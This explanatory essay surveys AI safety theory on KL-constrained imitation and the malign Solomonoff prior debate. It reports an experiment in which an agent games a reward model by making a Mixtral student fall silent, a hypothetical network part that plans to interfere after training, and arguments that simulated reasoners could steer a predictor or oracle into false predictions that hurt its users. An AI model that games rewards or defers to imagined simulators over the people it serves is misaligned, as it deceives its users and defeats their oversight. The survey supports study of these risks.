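More training data makes the imitator more accurate, but it makes the limit safer only extremely slowly. The amount of data affects the bound mainly through K(E), since events that have never happened tend to be more complicated after a long record than after a short one. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest new event last month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "it is now day T", so this complexity grows slowly for the same reason that the weight of later triggers declines slowly.

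The software can also copy the imitator until a simple new event occurs, and only then use its allowance. The imitator has no evidence about what the user would do after that event, and the prior gives simple behaviour more weight than complicated behaviour. Approving everything would therefore use little of the allowance, however firmly the user would reject it.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral playing the student. The agent's reward depended on how positive another model rated the student's replies. They capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral over each conversation at 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits).

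An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With the larger allowance, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. The agent used much of its allowance on the first few silences, after which silence was the obvious pattern to continue and used very little. With the smaller allowance, the agent did the same thing less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred plain Mixtral's teaching to that of the larger-allowance agent in 89% of comparisons, and to that of the smaller-allowance agent in 85%. Silence was at least as frequent in conversations twice as long with the same total allowance.

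A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even that share of real conversations. The experiment is good evidence that simple, unlikely behaviour can be reached with only a small divergence from a predictive model. It doesn't test the claim that policies with nearly the highest possible reward tend to be simple, because silence would be simple whatever the reward was. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian imitator, and a teacher's silence is much less serious than a catastrophe. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest a more cautious imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree.

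### What no human does

Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, think an imitator is much less dangerous when nothing is optimising against it. Their argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) starts from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. A program that did so and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, and easy to tell apart from one. A more advanced imitator should be better at avoiding this obvious error.

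Cohen and Hutter apply this to an argument by David Krueger, who suggested that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". If so, an imitator might learn the simpler idea from a few cases where people happened to act optimally, and then pursue X far more thoroughly than a human would. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to explain all of its data, and that a model that copies humans in most situations but acts optimally in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome". Such a model is penalised for its added complexity, just as the switching rule is penalised for having to specify a date and a new behaviour.

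Cohen and Hutter also consider a neural network containing a goal-directed part that lets an accurate imitation through during training but plans to interfere later. This part makes the same decision throughout training, so a constant would work equally well. They expect training to repurpose the part's parameters for something more useful, such as recognising exceptions. This gives the accuracy penalty a concrete mechanism, although they say the argument isn't conclusive and depends on how the network is built.

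Their position is compatible with the result on KL divergence. If an agent samples its actions directly from the mixture, it follows the switching rule about once in a million times. If it maximises a reward and its policy may diverge from the mixture by up to 20 bits, it can follow the switching rule every time. Pure imitation is therefore considerably safer than reward maximisation restrained only by an imitator.

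The argument from what humans have done is weaker in situations that no human has faced. Nobody has had the chance to take total control of humanity, so the fact that nobody has done it is only partial evidence of what people would choose. Cohen and Hutter can still argue that very few people would accept human extinction, and that people don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful copy wouldn't know either. The user's record has a similar gap if nobody has ever asked for a million pounds. H implies a refusal, but a thousand correct predictions about small requests can't distinguish H from a rule that makes an exception for the first very large one.

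## The argument that simple simulated worlds would steer predictions

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that short programs whose simulated inhabitants choose to mislead would probably dominate the Solomonoff prior M if anyone used the prior to make an important decision. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate that followed, lists ten posts on versions of the argument.

### From a short program to a false prediction

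Christiano's argument has six steps.

1. Some short programs generate whole worlds. Such a program contains only the laws and the starting state. Christiano guessed that Turing machines with just two to four internal states can produce worlds with rich physics.
2. Life evolves in some of these worlds, since M sets no limit on running time. Some of it learns to reason and plan, and eventually the reasoners control most of their world.
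3. The reasoners discover the laws of their world and notice how simple they are. They infer that their world has a large weight in M, so what they do can affect the predictions of anyone who uses M.
4. They work out how a program might read a string of bits out of their world, for example by recording one particular spot at regular intervals. They then take control of the places that the shortest such instructions would read.
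5. They simulate other worlds to find people who use M for important decisions, and to learn what data those people have. They write the same data into the places they control and continue with accurate predictions. A program that reads those places fits the data, so it keeps its weight while less accurate rivals lose theirs.
6. When a decision comes up that they want to influence, they write a false prediction.

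Christiano calls the reasoners "consequentialists", meaning agents with preferences, and most later writers do too. The plainer word "simulators" refers to what the reasoners do in step 5. The whole program, their world plus an instruction for reading it, is a malign hypothesis.

The argument can work even if some of its steps are unlikely. If only one civilisation in 1,000 would take a given step, the weight of the malign hypotheses falls by a factor of 1,000, or about 10 bits. That loss is small when the rival programs differ by hundreds of bits, but the losses from several doubtful steps can add up.

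Nobody has to run these worlds either. Christiano imagines someone who reasons about what M would predict, and therefore about the simulators, without simulating them. The simulators can influence this person only if their decisions match the person's conclusions about them. If no civilisation would act for such an indirect reward, the argument fails. The simulators may also doubt that anyone uses M, since no program can compute it, as *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out.

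### Four programs for one typist

Mark Xu's post *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* compares four programs that predict what a person will type next, to find the shortest.

| What the program simulates | Describing the starting state | Finding the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person and their surroundings | Very long | Easy |
| The whole Earth | Long | Harder |
| Our universe from its beginning | Short | Very hard |
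| A different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours | Perhaps shorter still | Left to the inhabitants |

Xu thinks the third program may well be shorter than the first two, because the early universe was much simpler than the Earth is now. But the program's pointer to one person's typing is probably very complicated. The fourth program avoids most of that complexity if the inhabitants have already found the person and put the typing somewhere easy to read.

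The shortest program that predicts a person's typing could work by simulating another universe. Xu compares this to an awkward version of the programming language Python, in which every letter or digit of a command has to be typed ten times. Text in quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. Putting the ordinary program in quotation marks and running it with exec takes 66, and the saving grows quickly for longer programs. The shortest version of nearly every program therefore uses exec, so any safety feature of the awkward version that ordinary Python lacks would be lost.

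In 2018, Vlad Mikulik reduced the argument to the premise that, for some strings, specifying a world containing a reasoner who chooses to output the string takes fewer bits than specifying the process we would naturally think of as its source. If so, most of such a string's probability under M comes from the reasoner. Mikulik found it very plausible that such strings exist but doubted that most strings are like this. This claim is much weaker than Christiano's, and it doesn't establish whether a record of a user's decisions would be one of the affected strings.

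One critic of Mikulik's version objected that a string that is important to predict should be important for a simple reason, and that this reason should lead to a short honest program. Christiano replied that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler to locate than any other object on Earth. The camera's importance is obvious to a civilisation that studies the robot, but M gives no extra weight to important objects.

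### Sixteen bytes and a megabyte

Xu estimates the length of a simulators' program using the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a living cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. These rules can produce very complicated behaviour.

| Quantity | Xu's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
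| Rules of the game | 4 bytes | A real program of 6 bytes, which a friend judged to contain about 4 bytes of information |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | Exact for an 8-by-8 square, but a guess that intelligent life could start from one |
| Choosing a cell and when to read it | 2 bytes | Guess |
| Whole program | "maybe 16 bytes" | Rough total (the parts add up to 14) |
| Plausible range | 10 to 1,000 bytes | Guess |
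| Information in the data of someone making an important decision with M | At least 1 million bytes | Guess |

The 6-byte program is the shortest that Xu lists, and the others take 32, 39 and 96 bytes in other languages. Xu uses the minimum because simulators can concentrate on people whose universal machine makes the simulators' world look simple. This is justified only if someone uses such a machine. The starting pattern is more doubtful. Xu mentions a pattern of ten living cells that can grow forever and one of twelve that can copy itself in a related game, but neither is close to intelligence.

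Xu's argument depends more on the megabyte than on any of these. Xu reasons that once someone has observed a million bytes, any program that still fits must be at least that long, which leaves enough room for 16 bytes of simulators and a detailed description of what they want. But a program can be much shorter than its output. If our universe has simple laws, a program without simulators might generate the whole megabyte from those laws and a pointer of a few thousand bits. Xu's argument needs a megabyte that no short program can produce, which comes close to assuming that every program without simulators is long.

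A reviewer writing below Xu's post complains that verbal arguments make it hard to count the relevant quantities. The reviewer wants estimates of the number of worlds full of simulators among programs up to a given length, and of the number of people who use M for decisions among programs up to some other length. Nobody in the debate has supplied either estimate.

### Aiming only at important decisions

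Simulators save bits by ignoring almost everything that M could be used to predict. A program that fits one sensor's readings must distinguish that sensor from every other place in the universe. But simulators have no reason to copy data from the inside of a star, or from a sensor that affects nothing, so they can choose from a list of the data streams that matter to them. If the list has a billion equally attractive streams, choosing the right one takes about 30 bits.

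The choice of universal machine narrows the list further. Simulators whose world has a short program on one machine and a long one on another will concentrate on people who use the first machine. Xu guesses that this leaves between one universe in a million and one in a billion, which saves 20 to 30 bits. If only one decision in 1,000 is important enough to influence, that saves another 10 bits.

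This saving is called the anthropic update. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains that simulators can take into account that the data is being fed to a predictor with a particular prior, whereas Solomonoff induction cannot do so by itself. To make the same saving, an honest program would have to contain a definition of an important decision and a description of the universal machine. Describing a machine in its own language can take more bits than describing a simple world. The program for the simulators' world doesn't need this description, because the simulators can guess that the machine that matters is one on which their world has a short description.

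Christiano also argues that simulators should gain weight on average as data come in if they copy the data streams that people feed into M for important decisions. They would copy each stream in proportion to its frequency, weighted by importance, and no way of assigning probabilities to the streams has a better average log loss than that. But the average is over all the important decisions, so an honest program for one particular user could still predict that user's data better than the simulators do.

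### Channels the simulators cannot control

The simplest way to read a Game of Life world is to record one cell, starting at the first tick. The record would begin long before any life evolved, so the simulators couldn't change that part. Most of our universe is likewise too far away for humans ever to affect.

Xu gives Christiano's answer that honest programs have a similar problem. When software predicts a user, it has no records from the early universe, so an honest program must also specify a late starting time. Specifying a late time need not take many bits, since large numbers such as 2^1,000,000 have short programs.

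A reader of Mikulik's post suggested another way to start late. The program could watch one place until a special signal appears, and record only what comes after it. The simulators could then send the signal whenever they were ready, but it must not occur naturally before then. If the place produced random bits, a given 20-bit signal would turn up after about a million readings. A random-looking 200-bit signal would be safe but would add about 200 bits to the program. A signal with a simple pattern would add fewer bits, but ordinary physics might produce it first.

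A channel might also be too fast for simulators to use. If a program records a cell at every tick, they can't compute each bit of a person's data between one tick and the next. They could compute the bits in advance and transmit them later, but they may be physically unable to set a cell to any value they like at every tick. They would then have to use a slower channel, which might need only a slightly longer instruction.

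Predicting a user's answers to spending requests is more complicated because the best version of M for this task treats each request as an input. A program that runs the simulators' world would have to put the requests into that world as well as read the answers out. Christiano said he had thought less about this case but expected it to make little difference. The inputs could still add many bits, since the simulators would have to notice each request and respond to it.

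### The cost to the simulators

M doesn't penalise slow programs, but people living inside a program have limited computing resources. Simulators would have to study huge numbers of possible universes to gain a little influence over strangers, and they might prefer to use those resources in their own universe.

Xu replies that most of the work need only be done once, because the same research can be used to influence many universes, and that some worlds have far more computing power than others. Christiano adds that simulators can compute a person's data once and send the result through many channels. He thinks the hardest part is reproducing exact history. If accurate predictions depend on countless details of the past, even a large civilisation may lack the resources to make them, and M might be harmless once it has seen enough real data.

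Simulators could also use fewer resources by leaving the decision to chance. If a civilisation acts with probability 1/100, its expected use of resources falls by 99% and its weight falls by less than 7 bits. Michael Cohen, who later worked on the KL-divergence result, objected that the expected benefit should fall by 99% too. Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the simulators start with 1,000 times the weight of the honest hypotheses, they have 99.9% of the total. With a hundredth of that weight, they would still have ten times as much as the honest hypotheses, or about 91% of the total.

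That reply is correct if the simulators start with much more weight than the honest hypotheses. If the two start with equal weight, the same gamble leaves the simulators with about 1% of the total, and Cohen's objection is nearly right.

### Simulators with opposite aims

Different civilisations want different things, so some would push a prediction up and others down. If these influences cancelled, no civilisation would gain by trying to change the prediction. Xu doubts that they would cancel, because weights fall exponentially with program length and one simple world might outweigh all the others. Even a hundred equally simple worlds could share the influence, for example if each acted with a probability of 1%. They might also agree to push in a direction that suits them all.

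Christiano points out that cancellation can't explain why M would be safe. If few civilisations tried to influence M, each would have a lot to gain, so more would try. They would stop joining only when malign hypotheses already had most of the weight.

Opposing influences would not restore accurate predictions either. Suppose the user is certain to refuse a request. If half the weight belongs to simulators who predict approval and half to those who predict refusal, M gives approval a probability of 50%. Neither group gets the prediction it wants, and the software's prediction is useless.

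### An output that nobody inside can see

Cohen's main objection concerns step 4. He describes each hypothesis as a Turing machine with several tapes. The world's inhabitants live on the work tapes, where the machine does its calculations. The machine writes its output on a separate tape, which it never reads, so nothing written there can affect the inhabitants. They could study their world forever without learning how the machine turns it into bits.

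The inhabitants also have very little basis for guessing the output rule. For every machine that writes 1 in a particular situation, another of the same size does the same on the work tapes but writes 0. Cohen considers a machine that has ten internal states and reads three tapes, each showing a 0 or a 1. It can be in 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 situations, and in each one the output rule could be to write 0, write 1 or write nothing. That allows 3^80 output rules for the same world, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. If all the rules are equally likely, the inhabitants can't find the right one more often than a random guess would, however intelligent they are.

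On this view, building a beacon in a conspicuous place wouldn't help, because the inhabitants have no reason to think the output rule reads the places that are special to them. Cohen also argues that a world whose output already matches somebody's data is probably producing it from complicated events, since a much shorter program could produce anything simple. Inhabitants who wanted to change the output would have to change large parts of their society, without knowing what effect this would have.

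Christiano accepts that the simulators can't discover the output rule, but denies that they need to. Many programs contain the same world but read it in different ways. The simulators want the programs that output their chosen sequence to have as much total weight as possible. They will fail in nearly all of the programs, but an honest program needs an unusual output rule too. None of the 3^80 rules in Cohen's example reads the data from a particular camera, which would require a machine with many more states.

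The user's data rule out wrong guesses about how to read the simulators' output. Suppose the simulators send their sequence as particles at two energies, high for 1 and low for 0. A program that reads high as 0 outputs the sequence with every bit reversed. This doesn't match the data, so the program drops out before it can make any false predictions. A program that reads the energies correctly matches the data and then outputs whatever the simulators send next. Because the simulators don't know which way round the bits are, this program needs one extra bit to specify which energy means 1. An honest program that reads a sensor needs the same extra bit.

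Simulators can also use many channels at once. Christiano suggests unusually energetic physics experiments, patterns made of star-sized clumps of matter, and enormous numbers of identical cameras. A record on an ordinary hard drive is a faint magnetic pattern on a moving object, and nobody designed it to be easy to find from the laws of physics. Suppose that one output rule in 2^100 reads a channel that the simulators control, while one in 2^1,000 reads the user's record. The simulators are wrong about nearly every rule, as Cohen says, but they still start 900 bits ahead. They lose some of that lead because they also have to choose this user's data from everything else they might send.

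This is a good answer to the claim that ignorance makes control impossible. Cohen's calculation puts an upper limit on how often the simulators can guess the true output rule, but it doesn't compare their channels with the camera. Cohen later accepted that the inhabitants are not completely ignorant, because the output is likely to be simple relative to their world. If they write out a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere, that string becomes slightly more likely to appear in the output. He still thought this gave them very weak and imprecise control.

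### An honest program that aims as well

Another of Cohen's objections is harder to answer. Perhaps a program could search directly for data that matter to people who use M, and output those data without involving any simulators. It would save as many bits by aiming at important decisions, but nothing in it would have a motive to mislead anyone. Cohen estimated how many bits each approach would take.

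| Requirement | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not begun before they are ready | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to mislead | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Simulators, total** | **96** | |
| **Direct search for important data** | **30** | 18–100 |

On these figures, the direct search has 2^66 times the weight of the simulators. The figures are all guesses, and Cohen's ranges show only how far he expected his estimates to move after another hour of thought.

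Christiano replied that something that takes fewer bits to specify could replace the first three requirements. A program could search many worlds for a message that its senders clearly meant someone to find, and simulators could design their messages to suit such a search. Cohen agreed that this would save a lot of bits. He reduced his estimate for controlling the output from 40 bits to 25, and tentatively put the difference between searching for messages and searching for important data at 8 to 15 bits. Christiano thought it extremely likely that messages would be easier to find than important data, because an important decision need not look like anything in particular.

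They also disagreed about motives. The last two requirements for the simulators total 20 bits, which means only about one civilisation in a million would try to mislead someone in this way. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not indefensible. Cohen's 5 bits for misleading imply that 31 out of 32 civilisations that controlled their output would keep it accurate. He reasoned that if they believed someone was running their world to make predictions, a false prediction could end their existence. Christiano doesn't think they would fear this, because nobody has to be running their world.

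The direct search is a serious rival, and Christiano's answer to it depends on an unmeasured difference between two short descriptions. The search would have to describe the universal machine. The simulators can infer the machine, but they have to evolve first and then want to interfere. Neither Christiano nor Cohen could write out either program, so their confidence rests mostly on intuition.

### The price of a pointer

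Leaving the direct search aside, the dispute comes down to a comparison between two lengths:

honest program = laws of our world + pointer to the user's data

simulators' program = laws of their world + instruction to read a channel they control + bits for choosing this user's data and deciding to act

Here "laws" includes the starting state. The simulators dominate M if their total description length is clearly smaller. That depends on how many bits it takes to point to the real data stream, compared with how many it takes to specify a world that contains simulators and a channel they control.

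Cole Wyeth reaches nearly the same comparison in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). Wyeth had dismissed the argument because simulators must locate our planet too. He now accepts that they can specify most of this location in few bits, since they consider only places where someone makes decisions. But their world must meet some strict conditions. Life has to evolve fairly early, because the program may need many bits to point to a very late time. It also has to evolve by itself, because a program that contained a definition of intelligence could use it to find the predictor in our world directly, without the simulators. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that M is probably not malign in practice.

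Wyeth also quotes a calculation by Wei Dai, who imagines simulators that share our laws of physics and can build a trillion copies of our planet. Wei Dai argues that each copy would have about the same weight as the original, so together the copies would far outweigh it. Wyeth denies that a trillion copies have a trillion times the weight of one. Selecting one copy out of a trillion generally takes about 40 extra bits, which cancels the gain from having so many.

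Which program is shorter can depend on the length of the pointer to the real data. Suppose the laws of each world take 300 bits, the simulators' channel takes 100, and choosing the user's data and deciding to act take 50 in total. The simulators' program is then 450 bits long. If the pointer takes 1,000 bits, the honest program is 1,300 bits long, which is 850 more than the simulators' program. If the pointer takes only 100 bits, the honest program is 400 bits long, and the simulators' program, at 50 bits longer, has less than a quadrillionth of its weight.

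The honest program doesn't have to simulate a world. H takes 30 bits, while the lowest figure in Xu's range is 80, so simulators would have little weight in predicting a user who follows H exactly. They could gain weight if the user makes mistakes. The 40-bit version of H with random slips loses about 0.29 bits a day because it can't predict the slips. If simulators could reproduce the user's history exactly, their 450-bit program would lose nothing and would catch up after about 1,430 days.

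A better local model would delay the simulators. The 200-bit policy that expects slips before holidays loses only 0.1 bits a day, so the simulators would need 2,500 days to catch up with it. An honest simulation of our world, at 1,300 bits, would need 11,000 days, or about 30 years. By then the simulators would have led both for more than two decades, unless they had already used their lead to make a false prediction.

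## Whether the simulated-worlds argument depends on Solomonoff induction

Christiano's simulators have to work out how other people will use the Solomonoff prior M, but they live inside a program, and no program can compute M. Some critics think this defeats the argument. Others think the argument never depended on M, and that simulators could mislead quite different kinds of predictor.

### Reasoning about a prior that no program can compute

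The blogger nostalgebraist described the difficulty in 2024. Suppose the simulators look for worlds in which somebody uses M. No program can simulate a world where something can compute M, so anyone in a computable world can use only a computable approximation of it. The simulators can study the approximation, but it isn't clear that they can influence it.

The simulators may have no influence because a practical approximation of M would probably leave out the program for their world. People who build a predictor want answers soon, so they will favour fast programs. The program for the simulators' world is short but very slow, since it has to run whole galaxies before it predicts anything. So the simulators can influence M, which they can't compute, but not the practical predictors that they can compute.

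Timing is also a problem. If the approximation does run the simulators' program, then the simulators are simulating a world that simulates them, and the copy of them in that world runs slower than they do. Suppose the copy advances one step for every 1,000 steps of the simulators' own world. When it reaches the moment at which the predictor reads their channel, that moment is far in the simulators' past, and they can't change what they wrote. Reasoning ahead of the simulation might help them find the channel, but it would be much harder to forecast which prediction will serve their aims in a world they haven't yet simulated that far.

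A commenter replied that people often influence a process without simulating it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess which signals the government trusts and where the other nine are weak. Similarly, a malign hypothesis only needs to predict more efficiently than the predictor that contains it. The commenter accepted that no hypothesis could do this if the predictor made perfect use of its computing power.

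The same commenter defended treating the simulators' approximation of M as exact, arguing that theorists often ignore small errors. But nostalgebraist pointed out that some small effects change the whole answer. For example, an engineer who ignores how differently the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing behaves will get the forces on the wing wrong. The same M would appear at every level of the nested simulations if simulators could compute it exactly. If they can only approximate it, each level may contain a coarser approximation than the level above, and nobody knows whether these approximations converge.

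Chess programs and reflective oracles give some reason for optimism about the series. Chess programs face a similar regress, because each player thinks about what the other is thinking, but a program can play well even if it treats the moves deep in its search as random. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that use the same oracle, allow endless nesting. But another commenter doubted that simulators could send a message through such an oracle. If their message depends on the oracle's prediction of it, the only consistent answer may be random noise, as in matching pennies. Alternatively, several answers may be consistent, and the theory doesn't select one. The first commenter replied that if only two of 2^100 possible messages are consistent, that still fixes 99 of the 100 bits. Neither commenter had a formal model of the situation.

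Charlie Steiner, who made his own estimate of the program lengths, suggests a way around the regress. The simulators study a world that is computable except that somebody in it finds a device that computes M. They run this world only until that person is about to use the device for the first time. Everything up to then is computable, including the data the person will feed in, so the simulators can copy the data into their channel and add a false prediction. The device's later answers are like noise for every program, so simulators who continue need one extra bit for each bit of those answers, but so does an honest program.

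This addresses the first use of an exact M. For approximations, one can restate the argument using a prior with hard limits on length and time, set high enough to include worlds with intelligent inhabitants. Such a prior is computable, so an objection based on computability alone doesn't defeat the argument. The objection from efficiency is stronger, because running that prior would take more computation than anyone could perform, and a predictor that people can run may contain no such worlds.

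### What enough data would rule out

A reviewer of Xu's post objected that M is guaranteed to eventually predict as well as the best program in any computable world, so simulators who keep making false predictions must lose their influence. In the earlier example, the honest program is 1,300 bits long, which limits M to about 1,300 wrong predictions in total, however many civilisations try to interfere. The reviewer concluded that enough data would remove the problem, but noted that no program can compute how much is enough.

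The guarantee limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. One of the replies to the review points out that simulators need only some important decisions on which the predictor gets no feedback and the ability to recognise them. They can predict honestly the rest of the time. The reviewer answered that people would then need training examples of every kind of decision that a malign hypothesis could recognise. But somebody has to think of those examples in advance, because the first real decision of a given kind might end in catastrophe.

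Readers had a similar exchange in 2025 in the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. One preferred to reason about a prior with hard limits on program length and running time, which has the same kind of error bound for programs within the limits. Another objected that a program with aims of its own can stay well within this bound by choosing when to be wrong. It can also lie without penalty about the results of options that nobody is likely to choose, because nobody will find out.

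The guarantee can also fail if the world reacts to the predictor's output or contains a second Solomonoff predictor, because such a world may not be computable.

- Suppose the user sees each day's prediction and does the opposite. The software is then wrong every day, and the limit on its errors no longer applies. No program in the mixture predicts the user correctly, so there is no honest hypothesis to push the malign ones out.
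- Suppose instead that the user trusts the software and does whatever it predicts. If simulators have most of the weight and predict approval for a million-pound request, the user approves it. The prediction has come true, so the simulators keep their weight, and H, which predicted a refusal, drops out.

The second case is the more worrying. A limit on wrong predictions gives no protection here, because the software never makes one.

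The reviewer therefore thinks that M is malign only in certain surroundings, and that the problem should disappear once there is a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely the commonly alleged failures of AIXI that such a theory would have to repair, and to prove that they occur. They concentrate on a version of AIXI that models its actions and observations as one history.

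A better theory of this kind might not be enough. According to the same reply to the review, a predictor based on a reflective oracle can handle other predictors in its world but seems just as vulnerable. This is probably right, because a decision without feedback gives simulators an opportunity even if the world contains no other predictor and never reacts to this one.

### A predictor that leaves itself out of the world

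Vanessa Kosoy thinks it is a mistake to blame Solomonoff induction. In Kosoy's view, a predictor is at risk if it prefers simple explanations, is Cartesian, and can reason well enough to work out what simulators might want. A Cartesian predictor's hypotheses are about its own stream of data and don't include the predictor as a part of the world.

Kosoy explains this with a story. Seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world. It soon understands the world's laws, which are simple and give no hint of a simulation. But it also wants to explain why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid or some water in the sea. It reasons that many simple universes contain civilisations that would simulate a world like this one, and that they would concentrate on the summoned being's point of view because its decisions matter. The simulation hypothesis therefore explains why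 it is the summoned being, which the laws of physics do not. The being concludes that simulators are its real summoners and sets out to do what they want.

The being's question is another form of the pointer problem. Kosoy uses the term "bridge rule" for the rule that connects a simulated world to the predictor's data. Malign hypotheses gain weight because their bridge rules can be shorter.

The simulated-worlds argument does not require Solomonoff's prior M. Kosoy expects any powerful agent to have a bias towards simplicity, so agents that use speed priors or neural networks could have the same problem. Systems too weak to reason about simulators have some protection, but they would lose it as they improved. Kosoy calls the argument informal and leaves the mathematics for later.

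One objection is that a speed prior would penalise simulated worlds too heavily. A reader of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* asks how an Earth whose data aliens control could outweigh an Earth that nobody controls, when a predictor seems to need to simulate the aliens to know what they will do. Kosoy answers that the summoned being estimates what typical simulators would want without simulating anyone, much as an economist can predict that a shortage will raise prices without modelling each shopper. Such reasoning might take little enough computation for a speed prior to allow it.

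Someone in the same debate replied that this is still a wasteful way to predict. A predictor that relies on hypotheses much more capable than itself has used its resources badly, and it would do better to learn directly the knowledge those hypotheses use. This is a good reason to expect well-designed systems to avoid the problem, though it doesn't show how to design such a system.

Another commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument about simulators, and thought no such argument could persuade a normal person to stab their family. Kosoy replied that people feel this way because they don't know the relevant theory. If simulators' tastes explained the exact values of physical constants and nothing else did, the theory would be much harder to dismiss. The commenter also asked why a clever machine should believe something that a clever human wouldn't. In Kosoy's account,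 the belief depends on who is reasoning: the summoned being has grounds to think it is a target, but a milkmaid has hardly any, so the two can disagree even if they know all the same facts about the world.

The first two of Kosoy's conditions are easy to recognise in a system that learns to predict its own input. The third is much less certain, because nobody has shown that a real system could learn enough about the values of hypothetical civilisations to act on them, or that its training would lead it to try.

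### The real planet and the simulated one

Cole Wyeth used to reject the malign-prior argument because he thought M's inferences were correct. He reasoned that if M gave simulators significant probability, people should too, and there would be no attack to worry about. He changed his mind in 2025 after conversations at a conference, chiefly with Sam Eisenstat. Any predictor in our world must run on a physical object, but M gives no extra weight to hypotheses in which its data go to a predictor, so it assigns a low probability to being inside a robot. Wyeth now thinks this probability is unreasonably low and could lead to unreasonable conclusions.

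*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* compares this to telling someone who believes in a separate soul that it is remarkable to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so a thinking creator must have wanted them to exist. A mind seems to need a special explanation only because the listener assumes that minds are not part of the physical world.

Wei Dai's calculation, which Wyeth quotes, shows how close the two program lengths could be. Suppose the real planet and the simulators belong to universes with the same laws but different starting states. Then

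real planet = K(laws) + K(its universe's start, given the laws) + pointer to the planet

simulated planet = K(laws) + K(simulators' start, given the laws) + pointer to the simulation

The second program doesn't have to describe the simulators or their technology, because both develop from the starting state. If the pointers are also about equally long, the simulated planet has about as much weight as the real one.

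Wei Dai also counts a trillion copies of the simulated planet, but the bits needed to select one cancel the weight they add. Wei Dai expects the copies to make up for the civilisations that never run such simulations, but if the copies add no weight, those civilisations reduce the simulated planets' total weight. The reduction is small if simulating is common, but about 10 bits if only one civilisation in 1,000 does it.

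Wei Dai argues that years without interference need not count against being in a simulation, because simulators can end each simulation soon after they interfere, then use the same computers for a new one that starts from the real planet's latest history. The total weight of the simulations would then hold steady. Wyeth objects that each program must also specify the moment of interference. Moments with short descriptions become rarer as time passes, so the predictor should eventually learn that nobody will interfere. This is the same slow decline in the weight of later triggers, and Wyeth accepts that the fear of interference could last for years, especially around important decisions.

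Wyeth also lists what the argument demands of the two worlds.

| World | Requirement | Reason or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators' | It has a short program | A long one would have little weight |
| Simulators' | Intelligent life evolves unaided | A program that defined intelligence could find the real predictor directly |
| Simulators' | Life evolves fairly early | Pointing to a very late time may take many bits |
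| Simulators' | The inhabitants care greatly about influencing other worlds | Wyeth suspects that this would be a philosophical mistake |
| Simulators' | They have a lot of computing power | They must run many simulations |
| Simulators' | They may have to coordinate with rival simulators | None of them can compute M, so predicting one another may be hard |
| Predictor's | It is computable and preferably simple | Otherwise the simulators must run far more simulations to include it |
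| Predictor's | The predictor can reason about the simulators | It can probably do so only roughly |

Most of the requirements on the simulators reduce their weight in M, and a large enough advantage in program length could make up for that. It can't make up for failing the last requirement. The exact M contains the simulators whether or not anybody understands them, but a real predictor that can't work out what they want won't be influenced by them, however much weight they have.

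Wyeth has also called the argument an unnecessarily complicated example of how a bad prior can stop an agent from exploring, as the dogmatic prior does.

### Deciding by probability or by what is at stake

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, removes M from the story almost completely. In this version, humanity has built an Oracle, a machine that honestly predicts what people will observe after each possible decision. Neighbouring aliens demand territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

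The humans would win on any normal calculation, and the president would be pleased. But the Oracle reasons that its experience of this moment takes little compute to simulate, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for each real one, and it is probably one of the simulated ones. The most likely reason to run such a simulation is to influence real Oracles that follow the same reasoning. The Oracle also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are, so the simulators probably favour the aliens and will show it a satisfied president only if the humans give in. It therefore predicts that the president will be satisfied if the humans give in, and they lose their territory.

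This is the ordinary argument that simulated observers may outnumber real ones, plus a motive for running the simulations. M becomes relevant if the universe is infinite, because there are then infinitely many real and simulated Oracles, and one can't compare their numbers by counting. One possible solution is to weight them by description length, in which case the simulators gain influence by placing a simulation where it has a short description rather than by running many. Matolcsi considers M's incomputability irrelevant, since the simulators could live in a universe like ours and the Oracle needs only reasonable guesses about them.

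The humans in this story made two mistakes. First, they relied on an Oracle whose probabilities differ from their own. A simulation built to fool the Oracle need not include a farmer on the border, so the farmer has much less reason than the Oracle to believe the world is simulated. Second, they asked for a probability when they should have considered how much was at stake. A decision about the border affects a large part of the universe if it is real, but almost nothing if it happens in a simulation that uses little compute.

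Suppose simulated versions of the decision outnumber the real one by 1,000 to 1, but the real one affects a million times as much as each simulation. The probability of being in a simulation is then 99.9%, but the real decision still affects 1,000 times as much as all the simulations together, so someone who decides by expected value should act as if the situation is real. Matolcsi makes an exception for simulators who offer something valuable outside the simulation, and regards that as a fair trade.

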